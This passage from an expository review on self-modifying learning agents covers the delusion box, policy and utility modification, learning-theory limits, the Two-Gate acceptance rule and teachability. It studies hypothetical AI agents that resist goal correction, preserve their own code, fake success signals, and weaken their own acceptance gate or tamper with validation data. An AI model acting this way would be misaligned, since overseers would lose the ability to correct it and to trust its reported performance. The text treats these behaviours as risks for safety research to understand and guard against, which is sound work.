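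The goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from the box's output.

Ring and Orseau then considered an environment that may rewrite the agent's code, turning it into a simpleton that always takes the same action. In their example for the reinforcement-learning agent, the simpleton also sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent can therefore get a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, but gets 0 once the environment has changed it. Its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive, whatever its designers meant to reward.

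The prediction-seeking agent has a similar reason to guard its code, since its simpleton version would expose it to the unpredictable outside world again. But it cannot see threats coming while it uses the box. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before faking success, or it might pursue the real goal, depending on what the goal is and how dangerous the world seems. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to choose informative actions, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

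An agent that values only its own survival may also stop learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because only that agent behaves as its designers intended. They argued most of their claims informally, and the case of the simpleton covers only two possible programs. A knowledge-seeking agent might also be of little use. For example, a hospital robot with this goal would have no reason to deliver medicines once it had nothing left to learn from doing so.

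### Changing the policy and changing the goal

The delusion box alters what an agent observes but not the agent itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets this problem aside and studies only changes to the agent. In its model, every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that determines what the agent will be at the next step.

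In *policy modification*, the second part selects the agent's next policy. In *utility modification*, it selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. Changing the goal can affect behaviour as much as changing the policy. For any policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and an agent with that function will follow the policy.

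Many programs that learn by trial and error do not modify their policy in this sense. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so the same policy can prescribe one response on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. On this definition, the robot's nightly chooser would also be part of the original policy, as long as it ran as written.

Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of valuing the future:

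- A *hedonistic* agent values each step by the utility function it will have after that step.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future as if its present policy will always choose its actions.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that whichever policy it installs will choose its later actions.

Suppose the hospital robot has two steps left. At each step it can drive to a ward or stay at its dock. Under its present utility function, u, driving is worth 0.9, because one trip in ten fails, and staying is worth 0. At the first step it drives, and it can also replace u with a function v that gives 1 whatever happens. With v it would have no reason to drive, so assume it would stay at the dock at the second step.

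| Way of valuing the future | Keep u | Switch to v | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | Keep |

The hedonistic robot switches because v will give everything a score of 1, including the first trip. The ignorant robot knows that only deliveries count, but wrongly expects to keep making them after the switch. The realistic robot expects that it would stay at the dock after switching, and scores this as 0.

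The realistic robot would not prefer any other replacement for u either. A new goal can affect the total only by changing what the robot does at the second step, which the realistic robot scores by u. A robot that still has u will take the best action by u, so a robot with another goal can at most do equally well. For example, if the robot with v kept driving, the switch would score 1.8 and the realistic robot would be indifferent.

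The general results cover endless sequences of steps. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility of each later step by a further factor γ, the discount factor, which is less than 1. The most it can earn is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each way of valuing the future:

- For a hedonistic agent, always switching to a utility function that gives 1 is optimal, because no policy has a higher hedonistic value.
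- For an ignorant agent, replacing one self-modification with another does not change the value it calculates, so an optimal policy may include a disastrous one.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

The proof of the third theorem proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy has been optimal so far, and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives that observation a probability above 0, so it expects less utility from this successor than from its original policy, and an optimal policy would not install this successor. The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so a successor might still act badly in others.

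In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when this brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. These agents may still change themselves, but only in ways that don't affect how well their original goals are met.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command and might afterwards care only about preventing anyone from reversing it. A realistic agent would not use the command, because doing so would make its future self stop trying to win. But the theorem does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never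 happened. The agent would keep its utility function and corrupt its input, as with the delusion box.

### When the agent chooses almost perfectly

A realistic agent in this model always takes the best action by its own standards. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model of policy modification but allowed four kinds of imperfection:

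- *Imperfect choice*: the agent may take an action worth up to ε less than the best one, counting all discounted utility from then on.
- *A wrong utility function*: the agent's utility for any step may differ from the correct value by up to ε.
- *Wrong beliefs*: the agent's probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to ε.
- *Impatience*: the agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

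They asked how much utility the agent could lose from step t onwards, valued as if step t were the present. With imperfect choice, the expected loss can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller.

This happens because the agent discounts later losses when it chooses a successor. At step 1, a loss of size δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may accept the successor if this is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The table shows this limit for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, when the agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards.

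| Step t | Weight at step 1, γ^(t−1) | Largest expected loss from step t onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.349 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.122 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 0.042 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 0.015 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 0.0097 | 10 (everything) |

An agent can come close to this limit. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, and installs a chain of successors that work for the first 44 steps and never again. At step 1, the discounted value of the reward lost from step 45 onwards is 0.0097 × 10, or 0.097. This is within the permitted error of 0.1, even though the robot loses all possible reward from then on. Lighter discounting delays this total loss. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still 1% of the maximum, it cannot happen before step 460.

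Without self-modification, the robot would choose again at step 45 with the same margin of error, and with 10 units then at stake, it could give up only 0.1. This comparison assumes that the unmodified robot stays within the margin at every step. A fixed policy that met the margin only at the start could also include stopping work at step 45. Self-modification is dangerous here because it can remove the procedure that would have kept later errors small.

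The limit also applies to the loss averaged over what the agent might observe. Suppose a fire alarm has a 1% chance of sounding at the first step. A successor that did nothing useful after an alarm would lose at most 10 units in 1% of cases, or at most 0.1 on average. The robot could therefore accept this successor, and if the alarm sounded, it would lose nearly everything long before step 45.

The other three imperfections do not compound. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals never installs a successor that it considers worse. Its successors therefore act on the same slightly wrong beliefs or goals, and the limit on the loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 units, and an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs causes a loss of at most about 1.65.

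A constant loss can still be large. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It must make an irreversible choice between a plan that earns 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, and a plan that earns nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. Using 0.9, the agent values the first plan at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the correct factor, the plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses about 86 units out of a possible 100 without modifying itself.

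If ε is 0, the limit is also 0, which gives a shorter proof of the theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues maintain that the theorem then holds only with probability 1, not for every sequence of observations. This difference seems to disappear because both papers assume that every observation has some chance of occurring at each step, so no finite sequence has probability 0.

These limits describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that actual agents will reach them. They also point out that the loss from step 45 hardly matters to someone who values the future as little as the discount factor implies. It matters if designers care about the long term and used a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable. An agent that knew how unreliable its choices were might be more reluctant to modify itself, but in this model its reasoning about its own errors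 is subject to the same error.

### Changes that the agent does not choose

In both models, the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that means only to drive but runs into a rock, which damages its computer and changes its policy. They wanted later work to cover agents that have to learn which actions modify them. Such an agent might have to make a change to learn that it is dangerous, and the change may leave it unable to use what it learned.

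Others can also change what an agent does. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied environments in which a human or another agent may override the learner's actions. They found that the response depends on the training objective, and that some standard agents ignore the possibility of being overridden. An ignorant agent may damage itself because it does not foresee such changes, but it also has no reason to prevent overrides, so its operators can correct it.

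### Goals that should change

The incentive to preserve goals helps only if the goals are right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to replace a utility function they specified incorrectly. In the two-step example, the engineers might want the robot to stay at its dock because an infection is spreading between wards. Under the robot's present utility function, their correction would lower the total from 1.8 to 0.9.

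*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) proposed agents that are indifferent to certain changes in their values, and so neither block nor encourage them. One way to create this indifference is to compensate the agent for whatever it expects to lose. If the robot received 0.9 extra units whenever the engineers made their correction, both outcomes would be worth 1.8. The designers have to specify in advance which changes qualify. An indifferent robot also has no reason to protect the means of correction, such as the engineers' radio link.

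A similar conflict arises if the agent is supposed to learn its goals. If each lesson replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to stop the lessons, because it judges them by the function it already has. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent probabilities over several utility functions and having it update them with evidence. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the pharmacist wants ward A or ward B served first. It earns 1 for the right order and 0 for the wrong one, and asking subtracts 0.1. It expects 0.5 if it guesses and 0.9 if it asks. The robot prefers to learn because its underlying goal, to do what the pharmacist wants, stays the same. Armstrong considers the problem fully solved for agents of this kind, but notes that the approach may be too restrictive.

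Exploration raises the same problem. Engineers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it does not settle on false beliefs about the world. These trials usually lower the agent's expected utility under its current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove the code that requires them.

### Agents that are part of the world

In both models, the agent can change its policy or goal, but the environment responds only to its actions. *Embedded Agency* rejects the idea that an agent acts on its environment from outside, because a real agent is made of parts of that environment. Tětek and colleagues accept that self-modification may not even be definable without a clear boundary between agent and environment.

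If others can read an agent's code, changing its goals may help the agent achieve the goals it has now. Suppose a second robot controls a lift and admits only robots whose code guarantees that they will give way to it later. After using the lift, the hospital robot would do better by refusing to give way. The second robot can see this in the hospital robot's code, so it would not admit it. The hospital robot would therefore gain by rewriting itself to value giving way. The coin-tossing predictor in Demski and colleagues' work creates the same incentive, but their assumption of a fair world excludes such cases.

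In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether. They defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. This describes real machines better, but measuring how well an agent performs does not show which changes it would choose to make to itself.

A realistic agent also has to predict its own later behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an alternative to AIXI that predicts its own future actions and plans only one step ahead. Its guarantees require an optimal policy to be among those it considers possible, which is a demanding condition for an agent with limited memory. The theorem by Demski and colleagues does not need such predictions, but it relies on a very strong assumption.

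### An agent with nothing to improve

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's first policy is already optimal. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from changing itself, by its own beliefs and goals, so the theorem cannot explain why an agent would improve itself. The Gödel machine also evaluates rewrites with its present utility function, but its initial policy may be poor, so it has a reason to look for a better one.

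Everitt and colleagues note that a rewrite could be useful if it made the agent compute faster without essentially changing its behavior. Their model permits this change, but the agent gains no reward from it because thinking takes no time or memory. The hospital robot has limited time and memory, and its engineers guessed its learning rate of 0.25. An optimal agent would already draw the best conclusion from every trip and would have no learning rate to correct. The robot must learn from a limited number of trips whether 0.5 would work better, and each change to its representations or update rule also affects how much it can learn from later trips.

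## Is it riskier to revise the representation or the learning rule?

Suppose the hospital robot also has to predict whether the east corridor will be slow. It could fail because it can't express the right pattern, such as "slow between 8 and 10 in the morning", or because it has a poor method for finding that pattern in its records. Revising the representation would help in the first case, and revising the update rule in the second. There is an argument that neither should ever be necessary, because a learner could start with every possible hypothesis and a single rule for choosing among them.

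### A learner that starts with every hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that might be producing its observations, including programs that involve chance. Each hypothesis ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Ten extra bits therefore reduce the starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The learner always updates these weights by Bayes' rule. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the results.

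Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses an example about ravens to show how much a learner's conclusions depend on its starting weights. A learner wants to know what share of ravens are black, and spreads its initial belief evenly over all shares from 0 to 1. Any exact share, including 1, then has probability 0, and stays there because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Even after seeing a million black ravens, the learner is still certain that some ravens are not black. If it had put half its initial belief on a share of exactly 1, it would be 99% sure after 100 black ravens that all ravens are black. Both learners apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their starting weights. Solomonoff's learner gives every computable hypothesis some weight at the start, so it never has to add a hypothesis later.

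It also learns quickly, if we count only the observations it needs. The squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones, added up over an endless series of predictions, have an expected total of at most K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true process and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that program has 100 bits, the expected total is at most about 69, so the errors must eventually become very small.

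The length of a program depends on the programming language, which Solomonoff's theory does not specify. For any string, however complicated, someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a natural language would have no such peculiarities, and that a short program can translate between any two natural languages, but they admit that nobody has defined "natural" rigorously. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of language changes the error bound only by a constant, and that the learner succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice. But if the translator takes 500 bits, the bound rises by about 347, which may be too much error for a robot's working life.

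*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the starting weights differently, by proving that another predictor can outperform this kind of learner only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about the data. But engineers often have such information. They know that corridors fill up when visiting hours begin, and they should build this in.

A more basic difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff's learner exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces the problem to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can define a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the next digit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the whole sequence.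 Every learner that a robot can run therefore fails on some computable patterns, and the robot may one day need a hypothesis that it did not start with.

Computable approximations can also take too long to run. Marcus Hutter designed a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and, at each step, runs every one that passed an initial check. If l is 100, there could be about 10³⁰ of them, and a computer that ran a billion programs a second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. Another of Hutter's designs solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from a constant delay that is the same for every input. Schmidhuber objected that such constants are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that a learner with a fixed search procedure, unlike a Gödel machine, can never reduce them.

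The argument for a fixed update rule therefore holds only for a learner with unlimited computation. A real robot has to leave out most hypotheses, and someone has to decide which ones.

### Choosing what to leave out

An *inductive bias* is anything besides the data that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others. Without one, a learner cannot generalise. Lu's query-making learner had to find a rule that assigned 0 or 1 to every combination of three binary digits. There are 256 such rules, but the learner considered only the eight that count the 1s among selected digits, so three well-chosen queries identified the right one. A learner that considered all 256 would still have 32 left after the same queries. For each combination it had not asked about, half of these would give 0 and half would give 1.

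A bias can also exclude the correct description. In 1986 Paul Utgoff published a method for changing a bias that had failed, using LEX, the program that learned when to apply each operation for solving integrals. LEX described integrals in a fixed vocabulary that had a term for integers but none for odd integers. The distinction matters for integrals such as that of cos⁷x. Because 7 is odd, one factor of cos x can be split off and the remaining six rewritten as (1 − sin²x)³, which makes the integral easy. The same trick fails for cos⁶x. LEX's vocabulary could not describe all the cases where the trick worked without including some where it failed.

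Utgoff's program, STABB, responded to such failures by adding a term to the vocabulary, which he called a *shift of bias*. It could derive the new term, "odd integer", from the steps of a successful solution. The procedure that compared descriptions with examples stayed the same, so this was an early case of an agent revising its representation but not its learning rule.

Utgoff described a bias as strong if it leaves few hypotheses and weak if it leaves many. STABB started with a strong bias and weakened it when necessary. Each new term let LEX express more concepts but also gave it more ways to fit the same examples by accident. A learner that keeps weakening its bias may end up with too many hypotheses to narrow down with any realistic amount of data.

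### How much a class of predictors can express

Learning theorists measure this danger with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way.

Suppose the robot predicts delays from the time of day, x, by answering "slow" whenever a polynomial p(x) is positive. For example, (x − 8)(10 − x) is positive only between 8 and 10. For any d + 1 different times and any pattern of "slow" and "fast", some polynomial of degree d or less produces that pattern. No such polynomial can alternate between slow and fast across d + 2 times, because that would take d + 1 sign changes and a polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1.

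With polynomials of degree 4, the robot can fit any of the 32 possible outcomes of five trips at different times, so a perfect fit would give the engineers no evidence about the sixth trip. If they allowed only degree 1, a perfect fit would be some evidence that the pattern was real, because the robot could not have fitted most of the outcomes.

The standard guarantee in this field is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. An engineer chooses a tolerable excess error, ε, and a tolerable risk of failure, δ. A class is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error is within ε of the best in the class. The guarantee is *distribution-free* if the same number is enough whatever process generates the examples. For yes-or-no predictions, a classical theorem shows that a class has a distribution-free guarantee exactly when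 its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

### The family an agent can reach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first released in 2025, applied this theorem to agents that change themselves. They divided a learner into five parts, each of which could change in the robot:

- The *representation* is the hypothesis class. The robot might raise the degree of its polynomials.
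- The *architecture* is the arrangement of components and the flow of information between them. The robot might add a second predictor that corrects the first.
- The *algorithm* is the update rule, including settings such as the learning rate.
- The *substrate* is the machinery that runs the rest. The robot might move its software to another processor.
- The *metacognitive rule* decides which changes to consider and which to accept, so it includes the acceptance rule. The nightly chooser has this job in the robot.

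An ordinary learner has one hypothesis class, whereas an agent that revises its representation moves through a series of them. Wang and colleagues considered the reachable family, the union of all the classes the agent could reach through changes it would accept. They proved that distribution-free learning remains possible if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension.

Suppose the robot raises the degree of its polynomial by 1 whenever this fits its records better. Each class it uses has a finite dimension (2, then 3, then 4), but the reachable family is the union of all these classes. It contains polynomials of every degree, so its dimension is infinite, and no number of trips can guarantee a good prediction for every possible hospital.

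Limiting the size of each class separately does not solve the problem. If the robot used only one polynomial at a time, each class would contain a single predictor and have VC dimension 0. But if the robot could switch to any other polynomial, the union of these classes would be as large as before.

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent would accept such changes if some available change always increases capacity without worsening the fit, and if the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity. Few designers would add such a bonus deliberately, but rewarding fit alone can have a similar effect if the delays are partly random. After 50 trips at different times, the robot can fit every delay with a polynomial of degree 49. This polynomial will probably mispredict the delays on the next few trips, which gives the robot a reason to raise the degree again.

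These agents approve a change if they can prove that it raises their utility on the evidence they have now. A Gödel machine would estimate its reward for the rest of its life, so it would count any provable harm to later learning. The theorem therefore concerns short-sighted acceptance rules, but these are the easiest for engineers to build.

The proof applies the classical theorem to the reachable family in each direction, so the mathematics is not new. Wang and colleagues contribute the choice of family, which means an engineer should examine everything the agent could become, not only its current model.

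### Changes to the other four parts

A change of architecture affects this guarantee only by changing which predictors are possible. If two differently wired networks can express exactly the same predictions, they have the same hypothesis class, and learning has the same statistical limits in both. Any sequence of architectures therefore corresponds to a sequence of hypothesis classes, and the same theorem applies. The class that an architecture allows can be hard to calculate, so engineers may have to rely on an upper bound, which must cover the union of all permitted architectures.

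Changes that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. Suppose the robot can use only polynomials of degree 3, but may add the output of one polynomial as an input to the next. Two steps can then reach degree 9, three can reach 27 and four can reach 81, so the overall degree can grow without limit even though each step uses a polynomial of degree 3.

The substrate makes no difference as long as the old and new machines can simulate each other, although one may be slower. But too little memory can prevent a learner from learning even an easy class. Suppose the learner has to find a whole number k such that the answer is "yes" for every number from k upwards and "no" for every smaller number. This class is easy to learn because it has VC dimension 1, but a learner whose memory has only 256 possible states must end up in the same state for two different values of k. The correct answers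 for those two values differ, so the learner will get some wrong for at least one of them.

Changing the algorithm cannot make a class with infinite VC dimension learnable, because the classical theorem covers every learning procedure, including one that keeps switching procedures. If the dimension is finite, the guarantee still holds after a change of algorithm, as long as the new algorithm finds the predictor with the fewest errors on the training data. In this framework, revising the representation is therefore riskier than revising the learning rule.

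However, the condition on the algorithm matters, because a bad update rule can ruin a learner without affecting its VC dimension. The small learner that halved its step size whenever its error changed sign could reach a point where its estimate hardly moved. It could then no longer find the best hypothesis in its class, even though the class had not changed.

An agent can also overfit its choice of update rule. Suppose the robot generates 1,000 rules and compares their predictions on the same 20 trips, and that each rule does no better than a coin toss. Each rule then has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 trips right. If the rules guess independently, about six of them will do this well, and the robot will adopt one that seems at least 80% accurate. More trips would expose the mistake. A small hypothesis class would also help, because the rules could then lead to fewer different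 predictions.

For one common family of algorithms, which adjust parameters in small steps to reduce the error on one example at a time, Wang and colleagues derived a limit on the expected gap between training error and true error. It depends on the sum of all the step sizes, M, and the number of training examples, m. If the constants that describe the smoothness of the problem are all set to 1, the gap is at most

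2 × M × e^M / m

With 10,000 examples, this is 0.003 when M is 2 and 0.15 when M is 5. When M is 7, it exceeds 1 and is useless. An acceptance rule could therefore let the agent choose its own step sizes but limit their sum. The proof requires that replacing a single training example not change the step sizes. This excludes the learner that halves its step size in response to its errors, and many others that adjust their steps to the data.

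Tuning can change a network's architecture, such as its number of layers, as well as parts of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate. Changing the number of layers may also change what the network can express.

### Two gates for every change

Wang and colleagues proposed an acceptance rule, Two-Gate, that keeps the guarantee. The designers first fix a family of predictors with VC dimension at most K. They also set aside validation data, which the agent does not train on. A change has to pass two tests:

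1. The new hypothesis class must lie entirely within the fixed family.
2. The new predictor's error on the validation data must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here τ is the smallest true improvement worth having, and ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family. The factor of 2 is needed because validation may overstate the old predictor's error and understate the new one's. If each measured error is within ε of the true one, a measured drop of 2ε + τ implies a true drop of at least τ.

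For n validation cases, ε is a constant times √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). With K = 20, the robot could use polynomials up to degree 19. Suppose it has 10,000 validation cases, the engineers want 95% confidence, and the constant is 1 for the sake of illustration. Then

ε = √((20 + ln 20)/10,000) ≈ 0.048

If τ is 0.01, the measured error must fall by about 0.106 before the robot may accept a change. A robot that mispredicts 25% of the validation trips would have to find a predictor that mispredicts no more than 14.4%.

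This threshold is very demanding. A standard bound for a single comparison between two predictors fixed in advance would require a drop of only about 0.034. The stricter threshold holds for every predictor in the family at once, so the robot can keep reusing the same validation data, even if it chooses each proposal based on earlier results. The designers must still choose the family and the thresholds before they look at the data.

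The robot cannot use this freedom often. Every accepted change lowers the measured error by at least 0.106, so a robot that starts with an error of 0.25 can accept at most two changes before it needs new validation data. A threshold of 0.02, with τ still at 0.01, would require about 920,000 validation trips, which would take 25 years to collect at 100 trips a day.

Two-Gate guarantees that, with enough training data, the final predictor will be close to the best in its final class, but not that this class is the best in the fixed family.

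### Does the theorem describe real learners?

The guarantees assume that all examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. The robot violates this assumption as soon as it acts on its predictions. If it avoids the east corridor at 9 o'clock, it stops collecting data on trips there at that hour. The hospital may also change its visiting times. Wang and colleagues accept that such settings need different proofs.

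*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses part of this problem for language-model agents that edit their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Its acceptance test is meant to correct for the fact that an edit may change the data used to evaluate it. The test also gives each successive edit a smaller share of a total error budget. With a 5% budget, for example, the first edit could have a 2.5% risk of error, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total would never exceed 5%. The statistical methods are established, but the paper does not prove that they are safe in combination when the agent chooses its own edits.

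Even when the data are well behaved, requiring a minimum improvement from each edit eventually halts progress. One acceptance rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires each edit to raise expected reward by at least γ, with a limit on the risk of error over a finite run. If the highest possible reward is 1 and γ is 0.05, an agent that earns 0.96 cannot make another acceptable edit.

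Another objection is that distribution-free bounds describe the worst case. Large neural networks often predict new data well, even though their capacity is far too great for these bounds to explain their success. Their training methods may favour simple solutions, and real data may have more structure than the worst case. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a fixed large network is different from an agent that can keep enlarging itself, and that nobody can offer a general guarantee for such an agent. That is correct, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean the agent will fail. The theorem implies that it would fail on some distribution, which may look nothing like the delays in a hospital.

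We can also learn from an unbounded family if we accept a weaker guarantee. *Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, adds a penalty for capacity to the training error and chooses the predictor with the lowest total. If we leave out some smaller terms, the penalty for a polynomial of degree d might be √((d + 1)/m), where m is the number of training trips.

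| Training trips | Penalty for degree 3 | Penalty for degree 19 | Extra fit that degree 19 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

With 1,000 trips, the robot would choose degree 19 over degree 3 only if doing so reduced the training error by more than 7.8 percentage points. With more trips, a smaller reduction is enough, so no degree is ruled out forever. If a polynomial of degree 3 is the best possible predictor, the robot can learn to do almost as well with an amount of data that depends on that polynomial and not on the whole family of polynomials.

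The robot can no longer state in advance how many trips will be enough, because that number depends on a pattern it has not yet found. Likewise, the error bound for Solomonoff's learner depends on the length of the true program, which nobody knows beforehand. The theorem by Wang and colleagues is therefore consistent with learning over an unbounded family. It rules out only a single guarantee that covers every member equally. Wang and colleagues also allow K to rise with the amount of training data, which gives a separate guarantee for each amount instead of one for all of them.

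### Who guards the gate?

The acceptance rule is one of the five parts, so an agent might revise it. Suppose the robot finds a change that would cut its error by 3 percentage points. Two-Gate would reject the change, so the robot has a reason, by its own utility, to lower the threshold. It might then accept a change that only appears to help because of chance in the data, or one that takes it outside the capped family.

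Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or if every change to it preserves the same limit on the reachable family. They suggest three ways to ensure this:

- The designers could make the gate impossible to edit.
- Something outside the agent could enforce it.
- A further gate could check every change to the first one.

The third option leads to a regress, because the further gate also needs protection. They propose to stop the regress by requiring every change to any gate to come with a certificate that the reachable family is still capped, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. Producing the certificate may also be difficult, because Lu showed that no general procedure can work out from a program's code what its features can do.

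For a robot, the simplest arrangement would be to put the gate, the validation data and the capacity limit on a separate computer that the robot can query but not edit. The validation data need as much protection as the gate, because a robot that could delete difficult trips from them could pass the gate without changing the threshold. This arrangement enlarges the fixed core, and if the engineers chose K badly, the robot cannot correct their mistake.

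### Agents that stop responding to correction

The same three researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin, extended the argument to safety training in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). They argue that testing how a self-modifying agent behaves today is not enough, because the agent may change into something people can no longer correct. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any changes it is allowed to make, it can still learn from new human feedback and apply what it learns to other situations.

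This paper divides the learner slightly differently. It keeps the representation, algorithm and metacognitive rule, but replaces the architecture and substrate with memory and the reward or utility by which the agent judges results. An agent could stop being teachable through a change to any of the first three. Suppose the engineers tell the robot to stay away from wards at night, and give it a few examples of trips it should not have made:

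- If the robot has deleted the time of day from its representation to save memory, it cannot express the rule.
- If it has increased its capacity greatly, it may record those trips as exceptions and continue to visit wards on other nights.
- If its update rule now gives almost no weight to corrections, it will keep learning about delays but ignore the engineers.
- If its acceptance rule rejects any change that lowers the number of deliveries, it will refuse an edit that would restore its sensitivity to corrections.

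Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent may have an incentive to make such changes because corrections can reduce its expected utility. This reasoning applies to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent if the corrections replace its utility function, but it applies less to an agent that treats corrections as evidence of what people want.

The extension is an argument, not a theorem. The earlier result concerns the number of examples needed for a guarantee over a whole family of predictors, and does not establish that an agent with more capacity will treat a correction as an exception. Large networks can sometimes generalise from few examples, and the theorem does not rule out their doing so with corrections. The first two cases also call for opposite remedies. A cap on capacity limits memorised exceptions but does not prevent the agent from deleting a feature that a future correction will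 need, so Wang and colleagues add a minimum standard of teachability to the two gates.

Engineers could measure teachability by giving the agent the same set of corrections before and after a proposed change, and comparing how much its behaviour improves on cases outside that set. They could also reserve some of the agent's adjustable parameters for corrections, so that ordinary learning does not use them up. Wang and colleagues accept that this would reduce performance somewhat. They recommend combining tests of teachability with hard limits on what the agent may do, which do not depend on its ability to learn. A speed limit in the robot's motor controller, for example, works however badly the robot learns, but it cannot cover a danger that nobody anticipated.

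They also ran a small simulation in which one learner stopped training when its step sizes added up to 2.4 and another stopped at 5.76. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between training and test error was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. After the same corrective training, accuracy on new correction cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second.

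This is weak evidence. The reported spread for each of those gains was more than 0.3 percentage points, several times the difference between them. The difference in the training gap was also smaller than the spread. The simulation varied only training time, and neither learner edited its own representation, update rule or acceptance rule, so the results cannot show whether an agent that did so would become harder to correct.

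## What should a learning robot revise?

A robot has to collect its own examples, and slowly. At 100 trips a day, the hospital robot makes 36,500 a year, whereas a simulated robot might make that many in an afternoon. Nobody can reset the hospital robot to yesterday's state. If it runs down its battery in the basement while testing a new rule, the next test starts there.

In *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, Bossens (2020) contrasted such a continual lifetime with the usual practice in AI, where a learner goes through separate, time-limited episodes. He added that the learner's observations may leave out something it needs to know, and that rewards may be rare. The designers of an open-ended mission may also be unable to say which behaviour is best and able to say only how much they like the behaviour they see. One of his examples is a robot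 that explores an unknown planet for 200 years without maintenance.

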